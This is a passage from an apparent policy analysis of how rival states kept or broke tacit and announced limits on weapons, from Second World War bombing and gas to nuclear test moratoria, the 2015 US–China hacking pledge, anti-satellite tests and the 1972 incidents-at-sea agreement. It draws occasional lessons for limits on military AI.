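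The rules also put Germany at a greater disadvantage. Britain depended on imports and could blockade Germany with surface ships, so it lost little by restraining its submarines. Legro replies that the Royal Navy had also neglected submarine attacks on trade when it expected to fight Japan, an island country that depended on shipping. That is good evidence that the British attitude was not purely calculated. But Germany still stood to gain more than Britain from such attacks in 1939, and a limit that favours one side so heavily is hard to sustain.

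### How the bombing limits collapsed in 1940

The understanding on bombing lasted about nine months. It was vague from the start, so the two sides could argue about which cities were undefended. Historians still disagree over whether the German attacks on Warsaw in 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940 broke it.

On the night of 11 May 1940, British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach in western Germany, possibly by accident. The British government approved a bombing offensive against Germany four days later. Germany had said its restraint depended on Britain's, but it did not retaliate. According to one of his generals, Hitler assumed somebody had panicked under the pressure of the battle for France, or that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had acted on its own.

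On 24 August, twelve German bombers looking for aircraft factories and oil refineries about 20 miles east of London overshot and bombed the city, killing four people. Hitler had forbidden attacks on London, and the crews went to the infantry as punishment. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and the RAF sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. Further reprisals followed, and on 7 September Germany began mass raids on London.

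Churchill may have known that the raid was a mistake. In July he had asked about being ready to bomb Berlin by 1 September. Some historians think he wanted to draw German bombers away from the RAF's airfields, although Legro finds little direct evidence for this. Londoners could see where the bombs fell but not where the crews had meant to drop them. A rule about intended targets therefore let each government decide whether to believe that a raid was an accident. A rule that a person must approve each AI attack would have the same weakness.

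Legro again points to culture. The RAF had spent two decades preparing to win wars by bombing the enemy's homeland, while the German air force had organized itself mainly to support armies. But the two countries' circumstances could explain much of the same behaviour. In May, Germany was winning in France and hoped for peace with Britain. By August, Britain had no army on the continent and few other ways to attack Germany.

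### Why neither side started a gas war

Restraint on gas survived several incidents that might have ended it:

- **Poland, 1939.** Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several German soldiers. German commanders assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
- **The eastern front, 1941.** German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard wounds. Their superiors decided that there was too little objective evidence.
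- **Bari, 1943.** German bombs hit an American ship in an Italian harbour. It was carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in case Germany used gas first, and the contamination killed many sailors and civilians. The Allies censored medical reports and prepared a statement that their policy had not changed.
- **Anzio.** A German shell hit an Allied chemical store, and gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

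The usual explanation is that fear of retaliation in kind deterred each side. In 1942, British officers chose to ignore strong evidence of Japanese gas attacks in China because retaliating might have brought gas attacks on India, which was poorly protected. The use of gas outside Europe also fits this explanation, since Japan in China and Italy in Ethiopia used it against opponents who could not respond with gas. Moral aversion does not explain why Germany refrained from using gas on the battlefield, because it murdered huge numbers of people with gas in extermination camps. But fear of retaliation did not preserve the limits on bombing, even though governments had also dreaded bombing before the war.

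Gas may have been of little use. German plans relied on speed, and chemical munitions would have clogged supply lines and slowed the advance. In 1944 the RAF did not want to give up high-explosive and incendiary loads to carry gas. Legro objects that military experts on both sides rated gas as valuable, and British tests in December 1939 had found it "a potential weapon of great value". In practice his explanation overlaps with this one, because an army built around speed will also have practical reasons to find gas a nuisance.

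Unreadiness partly explains the restraint in using gas early in the Second World War. When Britain heard in 1940 that Italy might use gas, the War Office doubted that it could retaliate. But unreadiness cannot explain restraint in the later years, when both sides held large stocks.

Legro tested four theories against seven episodes involving submarines, bombing and gas. Culture matched all seven outcomes, and none of the others matched more than three. However, culture was the theory he was proposing, and he did not score deterrence, low usefulness or unreadiness as separate rivals. Fear of retaliation and doubts about usefulness probably best explain why neither government decided to start a gas war. Culture better explains why both kept finding innocent explanations for accidents. It also helped that "no gas" was a focal point, a limit both sides could recognize without discussing it.

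### Korea: sanctuaries and a shared secret

The two sides in Korea did not completely spare each other's rear air bases. American pilots sometimes chased fighters across the Yalu River into China, and light communist aircraft raided airfields near Seoul at night, but neither side turned these breaches into a campaign.

A major raid on a rear base would have been obvious at once, and the attacker could explain an accidental strike. On 8 October 1950, two American jets strafed a Soviet airfield near Vladivostok. Washington admitted the error and offered compensation, and Moscow protested but did not retaliate.

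The best evidence of reciprocity is an April 1951 order that authorized the American commander, Matthew Ridgway, to strike air bases in Manchuria and on China's Shandong peninsula if the enemy launched a major air attack from outside Korea. American restraint therefore depended, at least on paper, on what the other side did. Communist motives are less clear. China tried to build airfields in North Korea from which its fighters could have reached the front, but American bombers kept wrecking them, so some of the apparent restraint may have been an inability to attack. Fear of a world war could also have held both sides back even without reciprocity.

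One limit concerned Soviet pilots, who fought American pilots from November 1950 in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. They wore Chinese uniforms, and their orders kept them away from the sea and the front line, where the Americans might have captured them. American intelligence heard them speaking Russian on the radio, but both Washington and Moscow kept quiet about their involvement.

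The political scientist Austin Carson, in *Secret Wars* (2018), explains this as a form of collusion. Both governments wanted to keep the war limited, and openly admitting that Americans and Soviets were killing each other would have created public pressure to escalate. Paul Nitze, who headed the State Department's planning staff, later gave much the same reason for the American silence. Washington may also have wanted to hide how well it could intercept Soviet radio traffic, but only the shared wish to limit the war makes the silence part of a tacit agreement.

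This kind of restraint depends on each government knowing more than its public does. The two governments could see the limit through radar and intercepted radio, but voters who might have demanded a response could not see the breaches. Commercial satellites and phone cameras make such a secret harder to keep today.

Only the United States could realistically have used nuclear weapons in Korea. China had none, and the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb only in August 1949. American leaders considered using theirs more than once, but they worried about Soviet retaliation in Europe, objections from allies, a limited stockpile and a shortage of suitable targets. Non-use set an important precedent, but it is weak evidence of a mutual bargain. The geographical limits and the silence about Soviet pilots lasted until the armistice in July 1953.

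### Announced pauses in the Russia–Ukraine war

Since March 2025, the United States has brokered or declared at least three pauses in attacks on energy targets in Russia and Ukraine. The parties have disagreed about the terms of each, although an announced limit should be less vague than an unspoken one.

The 2025 pause had the most detailed terms. *A list of energy facilities of Russia and Ukraine* (2025), a Kremlin text, covered oil refineries, pipelines, fuel stores, power plants, electricity grids and dams for 30 days from 18 March. If one party violated the pause, the other could consider itself no longer bound. But the two countries had negotiated separately with the United States, and Kyiv dated the start to 25 March, according to Meduza's *Russia says it will no longer observe moratorium on strikes* (2025). Moscow would therefore have considered a Ukrainian strike on 20 March a violation,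 while Kyiv would have considered it legitimate. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that the parties never reached a formal agreement.

Strikes on power stations are easy for the victim to see, but Russia and Ukraine had no agreed way to establish what had happened. Russia alleged more than 80 violations. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 18, 2025* (Evans, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2025) found that Russian officials had offered no evidence for most of their accusations. Ukraine also accused Russia of violations. *Russia says Ukraine attacked its energy infrastructure six times in past day* (Papachristou, 2025) noted that Reuters could not verify the six attacks Moscow listed. Some of the alleged strikes were in parts of Ukraine that Russia occupied.

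The Kremlin declared the pause over on 18 April. Evans and colleagues judged that Russian forces had meanwhile shifted their strikes towards civilian areas, probably to take advantage of the pause. If so, the limit moved some of the violence elsewhere instead of reducing it. Any fall in attacks on power plants could also have been due to the approach of warmer weather, when cutting off heating does less harm.

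A shorter pause followed in the bitter cold of January 2026. Donald Trump said that Vladimir Putin had agreed not to fire on Kyiv and other cities for a week. The Kremlin later said that Putin had promised to spare only Kyiv, and only until 1 February. On 2 February Russia launched 71 missiles and 450 drones, causing blackouts in several regions, according to *Russia Bombards Ukraine Ahead of Peace Talks, Ending Brief Energy Truce* (2026) from FDD, a Washington research institute that favours more pressure on Moscow. The attack did not break the promise as the Kremlin described it. Volodymyr Zelensky accused Russia of using the pause to stockpile missiles, which would explain the pause without any reciprocity.

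On 11 October 2026, Trump declared an "energy ceasefire" that neither government confirmed. Zelensky called it "news to me" (Cook, *Russia and Ukraine keep ignoring Donald Trump*, 2026) and said that Russian strikes hit several power plants the same day (The Straits Times, *Russia hits Ukraine power plants despite Trump’s claim of an energy ceasefire*, 2026). A Reuters story carried by KSL, *Russia hits no energy targets in Ukraine for first time*, described 13 October as the first day since the announcement without Russian strikes on energy targets, but Zelensky said that Russia had attacked energy facilities that day (NV, *Ukraine halted strikes on Russian oil refineries for two days*, 2026).

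Ukraine stopped attacking refineries for about three days at Washington's request, according to EconoTimes' *Zelenskyy Says Ukraine’s Energy Strike Pause Ended as Truce Details Remain Unsettled* (2026), and resumed on 15 October. The pause looks more like a concession to a country whose support Ukraine needed than a bargain with Russia. Zelensky had insisted that any truce cover the electricity grid. *'We have one refinery'* (Fornusek, 2026) explains that Ukraine's only refinery was already badly damaged, so a truce limited to oil would have protected almost nothing of its own. By early November, Ukraine was counting 128 Russian attacks on its energy sites in a week.

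Two weeks before Trump's announcement, Atalan (2026) argued in *Is an Energy Truce Viable in the Ukraine War?* that a truce could hold only with a narrow register of protected sites, independent satellite checks and graduated responses to violations. A register would settle most arguments about which sites are covered, and satellites could confirm many of the strikes, but both governments would still have to want the trade. Ukrainian drones nearly halved Russia's oil refining in November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say*, while Russian strikes were cutting off power in about half of Ukraine's regions. Each side would have to give up one of its most effective ways of hurting the other, so the register would need to protect both refineries and the grid.

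## Pledges matched by a rival without inspection

A truce on energy targets would have required Russia and Ukraine to stop attacks that were working. Governments at peace can start with an easier step, in which one announces a limit on itself and waits to see whether its rival follows. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear tests, material for nuclear weapons and short-range nuclear weapons. More recently, Washington and Beijing promised each other not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and Washington gave up destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. No inspectors checked any of these pledges. The longest-lasting ones mostly covered things the governments no longer wanted, so the fact that a pledge lasted is weak evidence that it restrained anyone.

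### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would hold no more if the United States and Britain also stopped. Both had tests planned and went ahead with them. In August, after Western and Soviet scientists had agreed in Geneva on how monitoring stations could detect explosions, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing for a year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union tested. The negotiations opened on 31 October. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower called the suspension "not, in itself, a measure of disarmament" but hoped that it would lead to cuts in weapons material.

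The Soviet Union exploded two more devices in early November. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, protested that Soviet testing had continued during the negotiations. He considered the United States released from its offer but kept the suspension for the time being, and the Soviet tests stopped. Waiting had little downside because the two countries had set off more than a hundred explosions that year and their laboratories had plenty of results to study.

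In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended the suspension to the end of the year. The Soviet Union replied that it would not resume testing "until somebody else does", as Time put it. In December Eisenhower let the American pledge lapse. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* declared the United States "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but said it would give notice first. From January 1960, the United States refrained from testing without a pledge to do so.

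Each side could detect the other's tests in the atmosphere because aircraft picked up the radioactive dust. Small underground explosions were much harder to identify because they look like earthquakes on a seismograph. American physicists calculated that a tester could muffle the shock a hundredfold or more by firing the device in a large cavern. *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a list of documents from the State Department's Office of the Historian, includes a December 1959 telegram on the latest technical talks. In it, the weapons physicist Harold Brown reported that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing.

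It was also unclear what counted as a test. Eisenhower had said that "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue. From January 1960, scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 experiments in which parts of a weapon released nuclear energy equivalent to less than a pound of ordinary explosive. American officials decided that these were not tests. Soviet officials, who had no way to detect the experiments, might have disagreed with that decision.

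France, which had made no pledge, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. These tests released Moscow from its pledge if its condition covered any country, but not if it covered only the powers that had stopped testing. The Soviet Union complained but held back for 18 months after the first French test. Nikita Khrushchev decided to resume testing during the crisis over Berlin. According to the memoirs of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who objected, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July 1961. He announced the decision publicly on 30 August, and the first test followed on 1 September. The Soviet Union set off more than 50 explosions in just over two months, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons.

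American monitors detected the first explosion at once but had missed the preparations. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks but needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric testing. Prompt detection therefore gave less protection than it does in the simple repeated game, where a state can retaliate as soon as it notices cheating. President John F. Kennedy said in 1962 that the United States would not offer an uninspected moratorium again.

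Even so, the suspension held for almost three years while both governments still wanted to test. Weapons designers on each side had new warheads to try, and their case for testing grew stronger as they used up the data from the 1958 tests.

### Osgood's graduated steps and Etzioni's reading of 1963

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, thought that governments could make such offers more skilfully. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he set out a strategy of graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, known as GRIT. A state following it would:

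- announce a small concession in advance, explain its purpose and invite the rival to respond in some way of its own choosing;
- carry out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival had promised anything;
- choose steps that the rival could check for itself;
- continue with further small steps for a while even if the rival did nothing;
- take larger steps if the rival reciprocated, and resist firmly if the rival tried to exploit one;
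- keep its ability to retaliate throughout, so that no single step could be fatal.

Eisenhower's offer broke several of these rules. It had a deadline, it demanded one particular response, and neither side could fully check compliance. The persistence Osgood recommended also addresses the problem of misperception that Downs and Rocke later modelled. A suspicious government can dismiss one concession as a trick, but a long series is harder to explain away. Choosing the size of the concessions is difficult, because the rival may think those small enough to be safe are worthless, and the state may regret any large enough to impress the rival.

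Psychologists have tried versions of Osgood's rules in laboratory games. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni looked for a trial among governments and argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that he had found one. On 10 June 1963, Kennedy promised in a conciliatory speech that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the government stopped jamming Western broadcasts. Moscow dropped its objection to sending UN observers to Yemen, and Washington stopped opposing full standing for Hungary's UN delegation. Khrushchev said he was halting production of strategic bombers. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones, and in October Kennedy approved a sale of wheat to the Soviet Union. Etzioni found that the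 exchanges slowed that autumn, before Kennedy's assassination.

The sequence fits Osgood's theory well, but other causes could have produced it. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. Two days before Kennedy spoke, Khrushchev had also agreed to receive American and British negotiators for test ban talks. Etzioni had himself recommended a similar strategy, so he was not a neutral judge.

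The opening moves also required little sacrifice. The United States had completed a large series of atmospheric tests in November 1962 and had no urgent need for another. This fits Osgood's strategy, which called for first steps that gave up little, but it makes 1963 better evidence about how to start negotiations than about how to sustain a limit that requires a large sacrifice. Kennedy's narrower promise had a clear advantage over the earlier moratorium because it covered only tests that each side could reliably detect. The treaty was also limited to detectable tests and needed no inspectors.

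### Parallel cuts in fissile material, 1964

In January 1964 Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, announced that the United States would make less of the plutonium and enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. It would close four plutonium reactors and cut its production of enriched uranium by a quarter. On 20 April he announced a further cut, bringing the planned reductions to 20% for plutonium and 40% for enriched uranium over four years.

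Khrushchev announced the same day that the Soviet Union would stop building two large plutonium reactors, "substantially" reduce its production of uranium for weapons over several years, and put more fissile material to peaceful use. Britain described its own cuts a day later. Johnson and Khrushchev had arranged the timing in private letters, so their announcements were coordinated rather than an offer and a surprise reply.

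Soviet officials could follow the American cuts in newspapers and budget debates. American officials had much less information. They could estimate total Soviet plutonium production only roughly, from krypton-85, a gas that escapes into the air when a plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Uranium enrichment releases no comparable gas, so analysts estimated it partly from the plants' electricity use. This method was becoming less reliable because the Soviet Union was beginning to replace its old equipment with centrifuges, which need far less power. Khrushchev had also not published a starting figure or a percentage, so even perfect intelligence could not have shown whether he had kept his word.

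Neither government formally withdrew or declared a breach. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, the war in Vietnam worsened relations, and no further round followed. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons that year and had closed ten of its fourteen plutonium reactors by 1971. The Soviet Union kept making weapons uranium into the late 1980s and started up another plutonium reactor at the closed city of Tomsk-7 in 1965. The new reactor may have been consistent with the pledge, because Khrushchev had never named the two reactors he was cancelling.

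Johnson gave up very little. He had told Congress in January that the United States should not stockpile arms beyond its needs, and its plants were already producing more than the armed forces required. He would probably have made most of the cuts without a Soviet response.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–92

By September 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up. Thousands of its short-range nuclear weapons were in republics that might soon be independent, and a treaty would have taken years. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced a set of American withdrawals and challenged Moscow to match them. Koch recounts in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that the Soviet leadership and close allies learned of the plan only hours beforehand. Most of the American steps did not depend on Moscow reciprocating. The exceptions were proposals for talks and a further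 formal treaty.

One of the immediate effects came on 28 September, when crews at all 11 US Strategic Air Command bases took their bombers off alert, leaving none on alert for the first time in over 30 years (Koch, 2012, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*).

Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October. On 29 January 1992, a day after Bush announced further steps, Boris Yeltsin confirmed the Soviet promises on Russia's behalf and extended them. The table shows what the two sides pledged on short-range weapons.

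| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all, about 2,150 | Destroy all |
| Nuclear landmines | None left by 1991 | Destroy all |
| Warheads for air-defence missiles | None left by 1991 | Withdraw from front-line forces, destroy half |
| Short-range weapons on ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft | Remove all, destroy many and store the rest | Remove all, destroy a third |
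| Bombs and missiles for other short-range aircraft | No pledge to destroy them | Destroy half |

NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, estimates that the pledges led the two countries to withdraw perhaps 17,000 short-range weapons from service. The total American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994 (Koch 2018), a deeper cut than any treaty had produced before then.

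Governments could see parts of this happening. By May 1992 Russia had brought the short-range weapons home from the other former Soviet republics, whose officials knew what was leaving. Destruction was harder to see, because a shell or warhead fits in a truck and a storage bunker looks the same from above whether it is full or empty. NTI points out that the pledges had no means of verification, so it is difficult to establish whether either side complied or intends to keep complying.

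The United States finished dismantling its nuclear artillery shells in 2003. The next year an American official, Stephen Rademaker, complained that Russia had not kept its promises, particularly on weapons for its ground forces. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the initiatives were gestures of goodwill and not obligations, and that Russia had carried out nearly all of them. The State Department has since accused Russia of not keeping all its pledges. American estimates put Russia's stock of short-range warheads at one to two thousand, but nobody outside the Russian government can say how many of these it should have destroyed.

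In 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station short-range nuclear weapons in Belarus, from which it had withdrawn them three decades earlier. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, which would reverse one of Bush's withdrawals. The initiatives had no terms for leaving, so neither government had to give notice or explain itself.

Most of the weapons the two sides gave up in 1991 had lost their purpose. American shells and short-range missiles in West Germany would have landed in East Germany, Poland or Czechoslovakia, which were no longer enemies. Soviet leaders wanted to get their weapons out of the republics before the republics left the union. Each side was slower to give up weapons it still valued. The United States kept bombs in Europe, and Russia kept a large and varied arsenal to make up for weaker conventional forces. Reciprocity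 probably still affected the speed and scale of the withdrawal, because Gorbachev would have struggled to order such cuts with American shells still in Germany.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. This informal agreement is the closest precedent for a limit on military software, because it restricted what states did with code while leaving them free to develop any code. It did not cover ordinary espionage. China could still steal the plans of an American fighter to learn how to defeat it, but was not supposed to pass an American company's designs to a Chinese competitor.

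The agreement required more of China than of the United States. The United States had long maintained that it did not steal secrets to help its companies, so by its own account it was promising to continue as before. China also denied such theft, but American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with it in May 2014. China had strong reasons to want foreign technology, but the promise let it avoid sanctions that Washington was openly preparing.

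The best public count of what happened next comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company, examined 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it found 262 network break-ins by these groups, 182 in the United States and the rest across 25 other countries. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that active intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. A Washington Post report quoted by China Digital Times (2016) gives a similar fall from an earlier starting month, from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016.

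Most of this fall cannot be credited to the pledge. FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. It found a further drop just before Xi's visit, and Beijing may have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment. The company pointed instead to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his campaign against officials who used state resources for themselves, American pressure and the public exposure of Chinese hacking units. The indictment of May 2014 fits the timing particularly well. Kevin Mandia of FireEye told Fortune (2016) that the indictments, the threat of sanctions and the agreement had all contributed.

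The count is also an imperfect measure of theft. FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks, and such data can't distinguish a hacker who has stopped from one who hides better. Some groups did get better at hiding. After a report exposed one group's main tools in late 2014, the group replaced them with tools that were harder to detect. But another group used the same tools and servers against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016, and better hiding is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 90%. Some hackers changed targets. One group that had broken into many American organisations until 2014 then appeared in Taiwan, India and Japan.

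Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. Whether they violated it depended on what they did with the data. FireEye described a group that broke into an American software company in December 2012 and returned in 2014 and 2016 to look at navigation files. Such files could help a navy or a commercial rival, and an investigator who sees only the break-in cannot tell which one received them. In June 2016 a senior American official told Fortune that the government was not ready to say China was fully complying.

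By 2018 American researchers and officials thought the restraint was over. Johnson (2018), in *China backed off from hacking U.S. companies*, reported that after a break of several years, Chinese state hackers had resumed targeting companies working on biomedicine, robotics, cloud computing and AI. That November a National Security Agency official said China had gone well beyond the agreement, and in December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men over a long hacking campaign that it said broke the promise. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war. If fear of sanctions had held China back, it would have had much less reason to keep the pledge once Washington was imposing tariffs anyway.

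China did hold back for a time from something it wanted, though probably more because of threats than reciprocity. The precedent offers limited encouragement for AI, because an army's targeting software doesn't leave traces on its victims' machines as hackers do. Private companies can examine hacked machines and publish what they find.

### Restraint in destroying satellites

Most Cold War restraint in space was tacit. Both superpowers had ways to attack satellites, but neither attacked the other's satellites, even though no treaty banned anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union began testing interceptors against targets in orbit in 1968 and ran its last such test in 1982. In August 1983 its leader, Yuri Andropov, made the restraint explicit by announcing that the Soviet Union would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space, as long as others also refrained.

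The United States did not match him at first. In September 1985 a missile launched from an American fighter destroyed an old American satellite. Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* (2026) recounts that Congress then barred further tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow held off. The next year Ronald Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. The Soviet Union did hold off, and the Pentagon cancelled the missile in 1988. This is an unusually clear case of restraint that depended on a rival's conduct, although Congress imposed it on a president who wanted to test.

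After 1985, no state shot down a satellite with a missile until 2007. The table lists the tests and shootdowns since 1985, with approximate heights and counts of debris large enough to track. China, India and Russia described their shootdowns as tests, while the United States said it shot down a failed satellite in 2008 to protect people on the ground from the satellite's toxic fuel.

| Date | Country | Height | Trackable pieces |
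|---|---|---|---|
| September 1985 | United States | 550 km | 285 |
| January 2007 | China | 860 km | More than 3,500 |
| February 2008 | United States | 250 km | 175 |
| March 2019 | India | 280 km | 130 |
| November 2021 | Russia | 480 km | More than 1,800 |

Debris at low altitude soon falls into the atmosphere, but debris higher up can orbit for decades. More than 2,500 pieces from the Chinese test were still in orbit 18 years later, according to *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a 2025 briefing from the Secure World Foundation, an American organisation that studies space security. After the Russian test, the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their capsules.

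In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles launched from the Earth against satellites. By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the same pledge, but China, Russia and India, the three rivals whose tests had mattered most, had not. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, China and Russia voted against it and India abstained, SpaceNews reported. None of the three is known to have destroyed a satellite since the pledge, but there is no sign that they held back because of it, and each had already shown that its missile worked.

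Violations of this limit are the easiest of the five to detect, because debris spreads around the planet and many governments and companies track it. A State Department bureau quoted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties". Like "no gas", it is also a limit of kind rather than degree.

The pledge required the United States to give up very little. It made explicit what had been implicit American policy since 2008, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). Carnegie Endowment (2022) observed that the United States had not declared any intention to field a dedicated weapon of this kind since the Cold War, and that the wording still allowed non-destructive tests. Secure World Foundation added that the pledge did not forbid developing such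 missiles or even using them in war. It also judged them poor weapons, because everyone would know who had fired and the debris would threaten the attacker's own satellites. States that want to disable satellites have less conspicuous methods, such as jamming and cyberattacks. Samson and Brett's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (Secure World Foundation, 2026) found that armed forces at war were using only non-destructive methods against space systems.

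The pledge still stands in December 2026, but the rivalry has moved to weapons the pledge does not cover. In July the United States gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, and the Lowy Institute noted that none mentioned the pledge. In September the United States acknowledged that it was operating weapons in orbit, and Russia responded that there was still time to stop an arms race, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). In October China fired a weapon from a satellite in an attempt to intercept a missile launched from Earth.

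China had never joined the pledge, and its test would not have broken it, because the weapon came from orbit and its target was not a satellite. Sources cited in *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) said the test left no dangerous debris. The test was also much harder for outsiders to see. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said China had launched a missile from the ground at the same time to disguise it, according to AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026). The public learned of the test more than a month later, through leaks to Reuters, and still does not know whether the interception worked.

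The two sides disagree about who abandoned restraint. Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, said that the United States and its allies had limited their space weapons in the hope that others would do the same, but that continuing to hold back after decades of Chinese testing would have been irresponsible (Altman, 2026, *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America's Top Commander*). China and Russia blame Golden Dome, the missile defence system that Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, which would place interceptors in orbit. Raju (2026) warned in *Space security governance* that the plan would give both countries an incentive to seek similar weapons. Both accounts are partly self-serving. But if American officials did regard their restraint as an offer, they never told Beijing what it would have to do to accept.

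Russia and China want a treaty banning weapons in orbit, which would stop Golden Dome. The United States prefers voluntary rules of behaviour, such as the one against destructive tests, which restrains the kind of missile test that Russia and China have run. The Lowy Institute concludes that each side offers a binding rule only where it gives up little that it values. It suggests that Congress write the 2022 pledge into law, which would at least show whether Washington is willing to be bound even where it gives up almost nothing.

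## Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

Under rules for encounters at sea and in the air, each side keeps its weapons and patrols and changes only how its crews behave when they meet. These rules require less than a pledge to stop testing or producing a weapon, which means giving up an option, even if the government had little use for it. The best-known example is INCSEA, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The United States and China later adopted similar rules, with much poorer results.

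### Collisions and mock attacks before 1972

During the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a largely coastal force into one that could follow American ships across the oceans. Ships from the two navies cut across each other's bows, aircraft flew low over decks, and crews aimed guns at each other. A single destroyer in an aircraft carrier's path could disrupt flying, because a carrier has to hold a steady course into the wind while its planes take off and land. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Moss draws on the naval historian David Winkler to trace these incidents to the Soviet build-up and to the Vietnam War, which brought the two fleets closer together.

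In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the carrier Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed, killing its crew. The greater worry was that a captain would mistake a mock attack for a real one and fire first.

The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The two sides needed only two short rounds, in October 1971 and May 1972. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith attributes the speed to naval staffs who discussed practical matters away from political attention. President Nixon's planned visit to Moscow also gave them a deadline.

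Soviet and American negotiators disagreed most about distance. The Soviets wanted to fix how close ships and aircraft could come to each other, while the Americans wanted general rules of good seamanship. A fixed distance would have been easier to enforce, but it would have kept American crews from getting close enough to inspect Soviet ships. The Soviets gave way in return for a promise to revisit the question. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who had led the Soviet naval build-up, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

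### What the agreement required of crews

The main provisions, as FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) summarises them, concern what a crew does when it meets the other side:

- Ships must take steps to avoid collision, stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring where sea traffic is heavy.
- A ship that is watching another must keep a safe distance and must not embarrass or endanger it.
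- Ships must not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges.
- Aircraft commanders must approach with great caution. They must not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
- Each government should normally give three to five days' notice of any activity that could endanger ships or aircraft.

Crews must also signal what they are about to do. A carrier must show the proper signals before it begins launching or landing aircraft, and ships must warn others when submarines are exercising nearby, according to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016). Most of the signals came from the existing international code, but the two navies added a set of their own in the first year. The signals let a captain explain an unusual manoeuvre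 to someone who did not speak his language.

In 1973 a protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships. The rules did not restrict submarines travelling underwater, whose movements neither navy wanted to reveal. They also did not limit the number of ships either side built, how it armed them, or where on the high seas it sent them.

### From a protest to the annual review

When a crew believed the other side had broken the rules, its navy could complain through the naval attachés, the officers posted to each country's embassy. Delegations from the two navies also met once a year, alternating between Moscow and Washington, to review that year's incidents.

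Soviet encounters with an American ship, the Harlan County, tested this procedure in the spring of 1980, soon after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The ship had gone to the Barents Sea to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the United States counted six Soviet violations against the ship between 11 and 18 April. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin, but two more incidents followed before the end of the month.

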